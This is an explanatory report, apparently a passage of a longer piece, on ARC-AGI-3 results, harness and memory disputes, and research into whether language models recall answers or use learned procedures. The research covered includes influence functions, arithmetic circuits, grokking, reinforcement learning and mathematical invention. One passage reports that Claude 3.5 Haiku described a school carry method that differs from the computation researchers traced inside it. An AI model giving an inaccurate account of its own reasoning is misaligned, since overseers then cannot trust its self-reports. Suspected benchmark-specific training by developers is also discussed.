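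The median covers only players who completed the level. When the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two people completed each one, not that most people did. Across the 25 public games, players completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Completion ranged from all ten players on one game to 2 of 14 on another. A score of 100% is therefore well above what a typical member of the public would get.

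### From below 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5% under the revised scoring. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. Part of this rise came from a change of harness. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. A second harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

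| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

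The standard-harness scores in the last three rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an account of the results that the foundation released on 4 December. ARC Prize's own score table lists one figure per model and doesn't name the harness. Its figure for Fable 5.2 is 97.7%, well above the model's 81.2% with the standard harness, so the higher figure presumably comes from the harness that keeps reasoning.

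Smaller and cheaper models have not kept up, even when they do well on the older puzzles.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.8% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.4% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on the static puzzles but 70 points apart on the games. Different harnesses may account for some of that gap. Even so, a model's skill at inferring a rule from given examples poorly predicts how well it will do when it has to gather the evidence itself.

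Systems designed specifically for the benchmark can score much higher. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that can run offline. The runner-up finished 1.40 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). Because these systems are specialized, their scores are not comparable with those of general-purpose models.

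### How models failed in May

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 attempts from a time when leading models could barely play the games. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

Most often, a model identified what an action did but didn't work out how the game worked as a whole. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth action, and had observed another key apply the paint by its sixth. It never combined the two into a plan, and it scored zero.

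Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, a game where the player breaks bricks with a ball, and wasted actions testing ideas that didn't apply. This is some of the clearest evidence that familiarity can hurt performance, because the model's knowledge of other games led it to misread what was on the screen.

Models sometimes won a level without working out its rules. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game in 37 actions while treating a click as a teleport for its character. The next level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on the targets.

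The two models tended to go wrong in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and stuck to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but kept considering others. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirror effect and then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

### The dispute over memory

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers another explanation for some of these failures. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and kept only its past actions and brief notes. A model that can't see why it tried something will have trouble learning from the result. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

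OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarised its history instead of losing it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. Lost context therefore explained a large part of the low score, but not all of it, since OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. The 38.3% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 30.2%, which was on the harder semi-private games.

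Chollet's reply, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, accepted general settings that are available to every customer but ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark. Results with such harnesses support that distinction. One that researchers had built around a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the score stayed at 0%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a harness that makes models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happens. In July, it reached 99% on the public games with models that scored poorly on their own. The foundation has released software that scores 100% on those games by replaying human moves, so a high score on them alone is not evidence that a system can learn new games.

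The argument resumed in September, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and advertised its 99.9% score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model had scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own software. However, the provider adapter gives the model no information about the games. It gives the model a memory closer to that of the human players, who could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The standard harness is useful for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, but it also tests how well a model writes notes to itself, which is a separate skill from working out rules.

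Memory mattered more than extra reasoning. With the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at its low reasoning setting to 62.7% at its highest. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning effort set to none.

### What GPT-6 Astra did differently

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic descriptions. In one game, its notes included "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the lengths of the coloured mechanisms numbered 8 and 10. Other notes recorded the positions of controls, or the player's location and direction after a given number of turns. Notes like these connect the effects of actions to a plan, which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had often failed to do even after seeing those effects.

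With the provider adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Leading models tended to be about as efficient as people once they had worked out the rules. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even after learning to finish the games.

In a separate test, Astra could also write and run code. It used these familiar tools to deal with new rules, as did the agents that generated Brainfuck from Python. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for fighting and for predicting the guards' patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what it saw.

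Astra is efficient only when measured by the number of actions it takes. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's definition gives more weight to the amount of experience a system needs than to the cost of its thinking, and Astra did very well on experience. But the definition also accounts for prior knowledge, and a model that had practised on thousands of similar games would need less experience of a new one.

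### Did developers train on this kind of game?

The private games can't have been in the training data if the foundation kept them secure, but their format could have been. Once ARC-AGI-3 was public, a developer could generate many grid games with hidden rules and the same controls, and reward a model for winning them. The foundation calls this domain-specific overfitting and tries to keep systems prepared this way off its official leaderboard. It can refuse a custom harness, but it can't easily detect such training when companies keep their training data secret.

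The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives reasons to be suspicious of Opus 5's improvement. Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format became public, and Anthropic has not explained the improvement. Opus 5 scored 30.2%, while Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives a score of 1.5% for Opus 4.8. ARC Prize attributed the rise to better logical reasoning.

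Guanghan Ning, a researcher at Fleet AI, tested the models on a private set of puzzle games called Witness and found a much smaller improvement. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games in this genre, though it couldn't show what data Anthropic had used.

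Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that a puzzle with familiar mechanics doesn't test novelty, and that one weak result on an unusual game could be an exception. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite a far lower total score. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3.

### The evidence from Witness

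Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Witness*, describe games in which the player draws a path across a grid from start to goal. Hidden rules determine which paths are valid. In the 2016 video game that inspired the benchmark, for instance, a path may have to separate black squares from white ones. If a path breaks a rule, the game rejects it and highlights the cells involved. The 17 private test games have 20 levels each, and a run ends at the first level the model fails to solve.

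Ning and colleagues gave 18 models a text version of the board and a record of their own hypotheses, but no way to run code. The team scored them with a formula like ARC-AGI-3's, using a baseline from team members who didn't know the rules. The best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 24% of all levels. The table compares older and newer models from two companies.

| Model | Witness, first 5 levels | Witness, all 20 levels | Levels solved, out of 1,700 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
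|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 22.8 | 1.8 | 203 | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.6 | 9.4 | 405 | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.0 | 3.4 | 262 | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6 | 11.3 | 389 | 62.7% |

The newer models' improvement was not confined to ARC-AGI-3, because they also got much further into these games than the older models. Over all 20 levels, Astra scored more than three times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Opus 5 scored about five times as high as Opus 4.8. But on the first five levels, which mostly teach the rules, Astra scored only 4.6 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 55 points more on ARC-AGI-3. This smaller difference supports the view that much of the progress was specific to ARC-AGI-3.

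The harness may also explain part of the contrast. When Ning and colleagues replaced the text board with the raw 64-by-64 grid, Opus 4.8's score on the first five levels fell from 22.8 to 11.0 while Opus 5's barely changed, so the gap between them grew from about 8 points to 19. ARC-AGI-3 also uses a grid of that size, so much of Opus 5's advantage there may come from reading the grid better. Training on similar games would produce that skill, but a general improvement in handling spatial data might too.

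#### Finding the rules and using them

A low score on an unfamiliar game can mean that the model didn't discover the rules or that it couldn't follow them. To distinguish the two, Ning and colleagues gave some models a written statement of the rules in eight public validation games. As a control, they gave the models general advice of the same length. The scores are for the first five levels, with extended reasoning switched off. The last row shows a version of Qwen3.8-27B, a small open-weight model, after reinforcement learning on 22 other games in the same format.

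| Model | No help | General advice | True rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 97.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7 | 68.8 | 98.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 8.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B after practice | 15.9 | 20.2 | 47.7 |

Opus 5 and Astra played almost perfectly once they knew the rules, so their main difficulty was discovering them. The untrained Qwen model did badly with or without the rules, which suggests that small models may score so low on ARC-AGI-3 partly because they can't carry out a plan in such games even when they know how they work.

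Practice raised Qwen's unaided score by about 8 points and its score when it was given the rules by almost 38. It had mainly learned to play this kind of game and, to a lesser extent, to discover rules. If the same is true of larger models, training on this kind of game could raise ARC-AGI-3 scores considerably without an equal improvement in learning from scratch.

Practice on the 22 games helped Qwen with rules that those games did not contain. It solved 122 of the 1,700 levels in the private test games, up from 67 before training. Its scores on four outside tests of rule-finding, which included ciphers and simulated physics, rose by an average of 4.1 percentage points. These gains are small, but they came from only 22 games, and a company could train on thousands. Training on a genre therefore teaches a model more than memorised answers, since some of what it learns carries over to new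 rules and even to other kinds of problem.

A harness that could run programs also raised Opus 5's Witness score on the private games from 30.6 to 68.1. Some of the programs tried several paths in a single turn and used the game's response to find the valid one. The score was 55.3 without the levels solved that way, and 4.4 counting only levels where the model worked out the winning moves without code. Running code can therefore let a model replace some rule discovery with search, although writing a useful search program may require a good guess at the rules.

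Newer tests are designed to make the genre harder to practise. *DiG-bench* (2026) has 70 handmade games with hidden rules and goals, and its designers keep most of the games private. Epoch AI withholds even the name of the game behind its *Mystery Game Puzzles*, so that developers don't know what to practise.

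## Stored answers and general procedures inside the model

A success rate does not show how a model produced its answers. A model asked for (7 − 4) × 7 may recall 21 from a worksheet in its training data, or it may get 21 by subtracting and then multiplying. To tell which happened, researchers can examine the training documents that made the answer more likely and the calculations inside the model as it answers. Few outside researchers have access to either, so most of the evidence comes from small or fairly old models.

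### Which documents made an answer more likely

The direct way to measure a document's effect on an answer would be to train the model again without that document. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining, in three steps:

1. Calculate how training on the document pushes each of the model's parameters.
2. Calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of the answer.
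3. For each parameter, multiply the two numbers and divide by how strongly the rest of the training data resists a change. Then add up the results.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. The document pushes the first up by 2 and the second up by 1. Raising the first by one unit adds 3 to the answer's score, and raising the second subtracts 1. Without the division in step 3, the document's influence would be 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. But if the other data resist changes to the first parameter ten times as strongly, the influence is 6/10 − 1 = −0.4, so the document makes the answer slightly less likely. The general formula is

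influence = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, f for the log-probability of the answer, and L for the model's prediction error on document x. H is a matrix describing the resistance, including how parameters affect one another. H is far too large to calculate for a model with billions of parameters, so researchers approximate it.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions on two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or simple equations. For each question, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by influence. The table shows how often the answer appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents.

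| Type of question | 7-billion-parameter model | 35-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

For reasoning questions, the influential documents often demonstrated a method instead. For example, the slope of the line through (1, 2) and (4, 11) is (11 − 2)/(4 − 1) = 3. Documents that gave the slope formula, or implemented it in code, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others, whereas different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. To check that this was not just because the slope questions looked alike, the researchers tested similar-looking questions that needed no calculation, and these mostly lacked the pattern.

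The documents contained few complete answers to the reasoning questions, which makes the contrast in the table less clear-cut. When Ruis and colleagues searched part of the collection, they found a full answer to only 1 of the 20 arithmetic questions. They found individual steps, such as 7 − 4 = 3, for 13 of the questions, but the documents containing those steps were not among the most influential. Their absence from the most influential documents is better evidence against recall than the missing full answers.

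The 5 million documents were also a small sample of the training data, so the sample could have missed a rare document that supplied an answer. The researchers think this is unlikely for sums with such small numbers. They chose types of problems that the models solved at least 80% of the time, so the study covers familiar tasks with new numbers, which is the weakest kind of novelty.

### Comparing answers with the training text

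An approach that takes less computation is to count how often parts of a question and its answer occur together in the training text. If 1,000 documents contain "capital of France" and 600 of those also contain "Paris", the counts give "Paris" a probability of 60%. In *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) compared such probabilities for many pairs of phrases with those that language models assigned. They mainly used the Pythia models, whose training text, the Pile, is public.

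The two sets of probabilities agreed best on trivia questions, with a rank correlation above 0.35, and the agreement grew with model size. Translation and the school mathematics problems in GSM8K showed no significant correlation. Larger models also produced more translations containing pairs of phrases that never occur together in the Pile.

The mathematics result is weak evidence of reasoning, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the problems. Wang and colleagues define generalisation as disagreement with the counts, so a model that wrote nonsense could score well. Their method would also miss documents that demonstrate the right method with different numbers, the kind that mattered most in the Cohere study. The evidence that models recall facts from particular passages is therefore stronger than the evidence about what they do when they reason.

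### How models add and subtract

Arithmetic is simple enough for researchers to follow some of the calculation inside a model. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four open models, including GPT-J, the model that multiplied common numbers more accurately than rare ones. To find which components affected the answer, they gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and checked whether the answer changed.

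In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough for correct answers to arithmetic problems. (A neuron is a single number the model calculates on the way to its output.) Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and others responded to properties such as an even first number. The researchers call the combination a "bag of heuristics".

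An invented example shows how rough rules can give an exact answer. Suppose one neuron makes results from 150 to 180 more likely, a second does the same for results from 140 to 165, and a third for results that end in 8. Only 158, the correct answer to 226 − 68, fits all three rules, though no neuron stores that answer or carries out the subtraction.

To test this explanation, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Several other rules still supported each answer, which partly explains why accuracy did not fall further. The problems the model ordinarily got wrong had more relevant neurons than those it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support in total, so its ordinary mistakes did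 not come from a shortage of rules.

In 2025, Anthropic traced how a more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated the sum at about 92 by adding roughly 36 and roughly 60. Another used only the last digits, applying the learned fact that 6 and 9 add to a number ending in 5. Together these give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* reports a similar split in other models, where some layers mainly approximate the size of the answer and others mainly work out properties such as whether it is even.

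The last-digit component was also active when Claude predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, a task with no written sum. The correct year is 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers swapped the component for the one that handles 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Because the component works for both sums and citations, it is a reusable procedure, although it probably began as a memorised table of single-digit sums.

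When asked how it got 95, Claude wrongly said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as schools teach. A model's explanation of its method is therefore poor evidence of the method it used.

Such networks can still learn a complete procedure, which neither study rules out. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small model to add six-digit numbers accurately and worked out the algorithm it had learned. They then copied its parameters into a larger model and trained that model on a mixture of addition and subtraction. The larger model used the copied parts for both. Small models like this one are trained on little besides arithmetic, while general-purpose models are trained on arithmetic mixed in with everything else on the web. The format of numbers may matter too. The models in the heuristics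 study read a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes it harder to work digit by digit.

### From memorised answers to a rule

Grokking is the clearest case of a network moving from memorised answers to a general rule. OpenAI researchers gave the effect its name after they trained small networks on tasks such as clock arithmetic. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 20 = 7, because the count restarts after 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. A network trained repeatedly on about a third of them soon gets all of those right but fails on nearly all the others. Its success rate on the unseen sums can stay low for thousands more passes through the same data, then rise to nearly 100%.

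Neel Nanda and colleagues found that one such network had learned to represent each number as an angle and add the angles. On a 113-hour clock, 100 is 100/113 of a turn and 20 is 20/113. Together they make one full turn and 7/113 of another, which gives 7. This procedure works for every pair, including those the network never trained on.

The network began to build this procedure long before its success rate on unseen sums rose. For a while it contained both the memorised answers and a partial version of the procedure. Training penalised large parameters, which favoured the procedure because it needed less capacity than thousands of separate answers, and the memorised answers eventually faded. During the long period when the success rate on unseen sums stayed flat, a tester who looked only at success rates would have concluded that the network was only memorising.

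Large language models may not learn arithmetic this way. Nikankin and colleagues examined versions of a Pythia model saved at different points in its training and found that no method suddenly replaced another. The earliest version that was good at arithmetic already relied mainly on the heuristics, and the model gradually added to them. Grokking experiments also repeat a small, closed set of problems many times, whereas pretraining uses trillions of tokens of varied text.

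### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

In grokking, the rule replaces the memorised answers, but a language model needs both. English verbs usually form the past tense with "-ed", yet a model also has to store that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analyse an exactly solvable mathematical version of this problem in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*.

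Each training example is a list x of d random numbers with a label y of +1 or −1. For most examples, the label follows a hidden rule, y = sign(w · x), where w is a fixed list of weights not given to the learner. For the remaining share ε, the label is random, so the learner can only memorise it. The data don't show which labels are random. The learner has to apply the rule to new examples and recall the random labels, which represent facts.

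A linear model can only learn a rule of the same form as the hidden one, so it cannot both learn the rule and fit the facts. If it learned the rule perfectly, it would get about half of the facts wrong, because their labels have nothing to do with the rule. Fitting the facts would make it apply the rule less accurately.

Farné and colleagues then consider kernel methods, which compare a new input with every training example and rely more on the similar ones. Let ρ be the similarity of two inputs, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For this problem, a broad class of kernels behaves like

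K(ρ) = aρ + bρ²

For two different examples with a similarity ρ of 0.01, the first term is 0.01a and the second is 0.0001b. For an example already in the training set, ρ is 1 and the second term is b. The first term therefore lets the method learn a rule from many examples, and the second lets it store the label of one example without much effect on the rest.

With a squared-error measure of loss, the best balance between the two is

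b/a = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

If 10% of the labels are facts, b should be 0.94 times a, rising to 1.45 times a at 20% and 5.28 times a at 50%. At these ratios, the method recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any kernel method of this type can. If b is too small, the method has to give up some recall to learn the rule that well, and if b is too large, it recalls the facts but does worse on the rule.

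This ability makes the kernel method improve more slowly as training data grows. When 10% of the training examples are facts and there are about 2.2 examples per dimension, the method gets 20.8% of new examples wrong, close to the best possible 20.1%. With a hundred times as many examples, the best possible error falls to roughly a hundredth of that level, but the kernel method's falls only to about a tenth. It is an open question whether any network can match the best possible rate and still store the facts.

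The researchers also tried a version with photographs, in which the labels for cats and dogs followed a rule and those for 1,228 cars were random. A four-layer network recalled every car's label even at the setting where it was best at telling new cats from new dogs. The network had learned its own representation of the images, and the theory does not yet explain how training produces one that suits both tasks. The result weakens the common inference that a language model has failed to learn general rules if it has memorised some of its training data, as several did with fixes from SWE-bench Verified.

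### A puzzle with the difficulty reversed

A learned procedure can also work on almost every case but fail on the simplest ones. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a 4-by-4 grid until they are in order. The training text was a million random starting boards, each followed by a list of moves from a standard solving program.

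The model then solved 99.9% of new random boards, and on 2,996 of 3,000 it made the same moves as the program. Memorised solutions can't explain this, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements and the model had trained on a ten-millionth of them. But when the starting board was one move from the solution, the model made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that was stuck. It also failed on a board that was already solved. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

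Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a training set of a million boards would probably contain none. Every training solution passes through a nearly solved board, but only at the end of a long list of moves. The model had learned a procedure for boards that start out well scrambled.

This experiment separates novelty from difficulty unusually well because the unfamiliar boards are the easiest possible. The model is tiny and was trained only on this puzzle, so its failure doesn't predict that a leading model would fail on the same board. A leading model has many other sources of information about what "solved" means.

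### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The training data in these studies are mostly examples to imitate. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on its own attempts, which could in principle lead it to methods that no document contains. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised success on a single attempt, but that the base model (the model before this training) overtook the trained one when both had many attempts. A hypothetical test of 100 problems shows how this can happen.

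| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 easier problems, success per attempt | 30% | 80% |
| 20 harder problems, success per attempt | 2% | 10% |
| 30 other hard problems, success per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| pass@1 over all 100 | 16% | 42% |
| pass@256 over all 100 | 99.7% | 70% |

The trained model is far more useful on one attempt, but it can no longer solve 30 problems that the base model could occasionally solve. The measured curves have a similar shape. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. On a set of competition problems, the base model could also solve almost all the problems that the trained model could.

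Yue and colleagues also measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model. They were about as probable as the base model's own most likely solutions, although this check used only two problems. By contrast, training on solutions written by a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's. This shows that the pass@k comparison can detect new abilities when a model gains them.

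One reason for the limit lies in how the training works. In a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and each attempt receives a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If only one of eight attempts is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, so training makes the correct solution more likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, all eight fail more than 99% of the time, so the model learns least from the problems that most require a new method.

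In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. They began each round by giving the model 256 attempts at each problem to find those it could barely solve or not solve at all. They then trained it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these before applying reinforcement learning to a wider set. Averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, this raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by 9.8 points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

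Although there were only about 60 solutions, they came from outside the model, so the gain is not evidence of what reinforcement learning can discover alone. ProRL, a 2025 study by Nvidia researchers, reported that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did extend the range of problems a model could solve. The gains described earlier on logic puzzles and one category of agent task are consistent with this finding.

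Each side makes an assumption about what counts as an ability. Those who see only a sharpening of existing abilities must say that a model can already solve a problem if it succeeds once in hundreds of attempts. Taken to the extreme, this assumption makes their claim empty, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, including a correct proof of any theorem. Yue and colleagues accept this point but reply that their base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number to run.

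People who conclude that training adds new abilities must assume that the base model could not solve a problem if it failed on every attempt. But a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt fails 256 times in a row 77% of the time. If training raises that chance to 1%, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) rises from 23% to 92%. This looks like a new ability, but training could just be making rare solutions more likely, as it does with more common ones.

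The distinction between sharpening existing abilities and adding new ones may be hard to draw for long problems. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would succeed about once in ten billion attempts. If practice on shorter problems raised each step to 90%, the model would solve the whole problem 35% of the time. The base model could already do each step, but no practical number of attempts would have produced the full solution. The evidence from 2025 supports the view that short reinforcement-learning runs on mathematics and code sharpen existing abilities in models of up to 32 billion parameters. It is a poor guide to leading models, whose developers use far more reinforcement learning on a much wider range of tasks.

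### What outsiders can learn about closed models

Influence functions require a model's training data and parameters. For most leading models, the public has neither, so outsiders can't use the method. Developers can, but Ruis and colleagues estimate that ranking all the pretraining data for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself.

Text matching requires only the training data and the model's output. Outsiders can search the public web in place of the training data, but they will miss any private or synthetic text the developer used. Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning requires the base model, which companies seldom release for their best systems.

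Tracing a model's calculations requires access to its parameters, so the public depends on what Anthropic chooses to study and publish about Claude. Even developers, who have full access, do not understand how their models do most of what they do, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Tracing how a model calculates one sum also doesn't show how it handles a different task, or whether a newer model calculates sums the same way.

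A model's behaviour can rule out some explanations of how it solves problems. A model that solves thousands of newly generated problems can't be recalling each answer, and one that fails on an easier but rarer version of a problem, as in the 15 puzzle, doesn't have a fully general procedure. But behaviour is much less informative about which procedure a model uses. If a closed model answered 85 to 36 + 59, it might have estimated the sum badly but got the last digit right, as could happen in a model that adds the way Claude 3.5 Haiku does. It might equally have used the school method and failed to carry the 1.

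## Whether new results are recombination or invention

In 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics. Outsiders can seldom see how a leading model reaches an answer, but these systems can't have memorised solutions that nobody had found. They may still have combined known methods in a way that nobody had tried. Whether any of the results went beyond recombination depends on what counts as invention.

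### What would count as invention

The philosopher Margaret Boden described three kinds of creativity, which Sun and colleagues adapted for their mathematics tests. Combinational creativity means joining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity means finding new ideas within a fixed set of rules, as a composer does when writing another fugue. Transformational creativity means changing the rules themselves. For example, geometers assumed for two thousand years that exactly one parallel to a line passes through any point beside it. In the 19th century, some dropped that assumption, which let them study curved spaces where the angles of a triangle do not add up to 180 degrees.

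These categories suggest a working test. A result is a recombination if it only chooses and arranges methods from earlier work in a new way, and an invention if it depends on a concept or method that earlier work did not contain. Exploration usually counts as recombination on this test, because it can produce a new object using only known methods.

Some apparent discoveries are neither recombination nor invention, because the problem had already been solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, tried GPT-5.2 on problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. On Christmas morning 2025, Barreto announced a solution to problem 333, but within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it in a 1977 paper. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives a similar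 case, problem 397, which had appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's olympiad team.

Some human discoveries are also hard to classify as recombination or invention. In 1947 Erdős used coin tosses to prove that certain networks exist. For example, coin tosses can decide whether each pair among six people are friends or strangers. Any four people form six pairs, so the chance that all six are friends or all six are strangers is 2/64, or 1/32. There are 15 ways to choose four people from six, so the average number of such groups is 15/32. Since that is less than one, some arrangement of friendships must have no such group. The proof combined averages and counting, both very old, so it was a recombination. But proving that something exists by choosing it at random became a standard method, and most mathematicians would now call it an invention.

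A single proof can also contain both recombination and invention. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem relied on a link others had found between the theorem and certain curves, but it needed a new technique to prove the required fact about those curves. Asking which steps were new therefore makes more sense than classifying the whole result. Even a single step can be hard to classify, because mathematicians can always define a new concept in terms of old ones. They have to judge whether known methods could easily replace the concept and whether it helps with other problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaging of existing work.

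### The argument that models can only interpolate

Some researchers doubt that language models could ever invent anything. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training fits a model to existing data.
2. A model that fits data is reliable only between or close to its examples, which is to say that it interpolates.
3. A truly new problem lies outside the data.
4. The model must therefore fail on such a problem, or succeed by accident.

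The sine curve illustrates the second premise. It is 0 at 0 degrees, 1 at 90 and 0 at 180. The parabola through those three points gives 0.75 at 45 degrees, close to the true value of 0.71, but −8 at 360 degrees, where the true value is 0.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, made this comparison in a podcast interview in early 2026. He works on new research problems, and he described models going from very clever to hopeless once a discussion moved beyond familiar material. But he also said that the training data are so broad, and can be combined in so many ways, that nobody yet knows how far interpolation can go. This weakens the third premise, since a problem that looks new may lie between things the model was trained on.

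François Chollet, the creator of the ARC tests, defends the first two premises in a textbook he wrote with Matthew Watson. According to Mynavi News, they compare a deep-learning model to a database that interpolates between stored patterns, and say that whether a language model can solve a problem depends only on how familiar the problem is, not on how complex it is. For months after its release, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilograms of steel and 1 kilogram of feathers weigh the same, because the web contains many copies of a trick question in which the weights are equal. Chollet and Watson think that larger models interpolate more finely but still have the same limit. They expect progress to come from combining pattern recognition with explicit, program-like reasoning.

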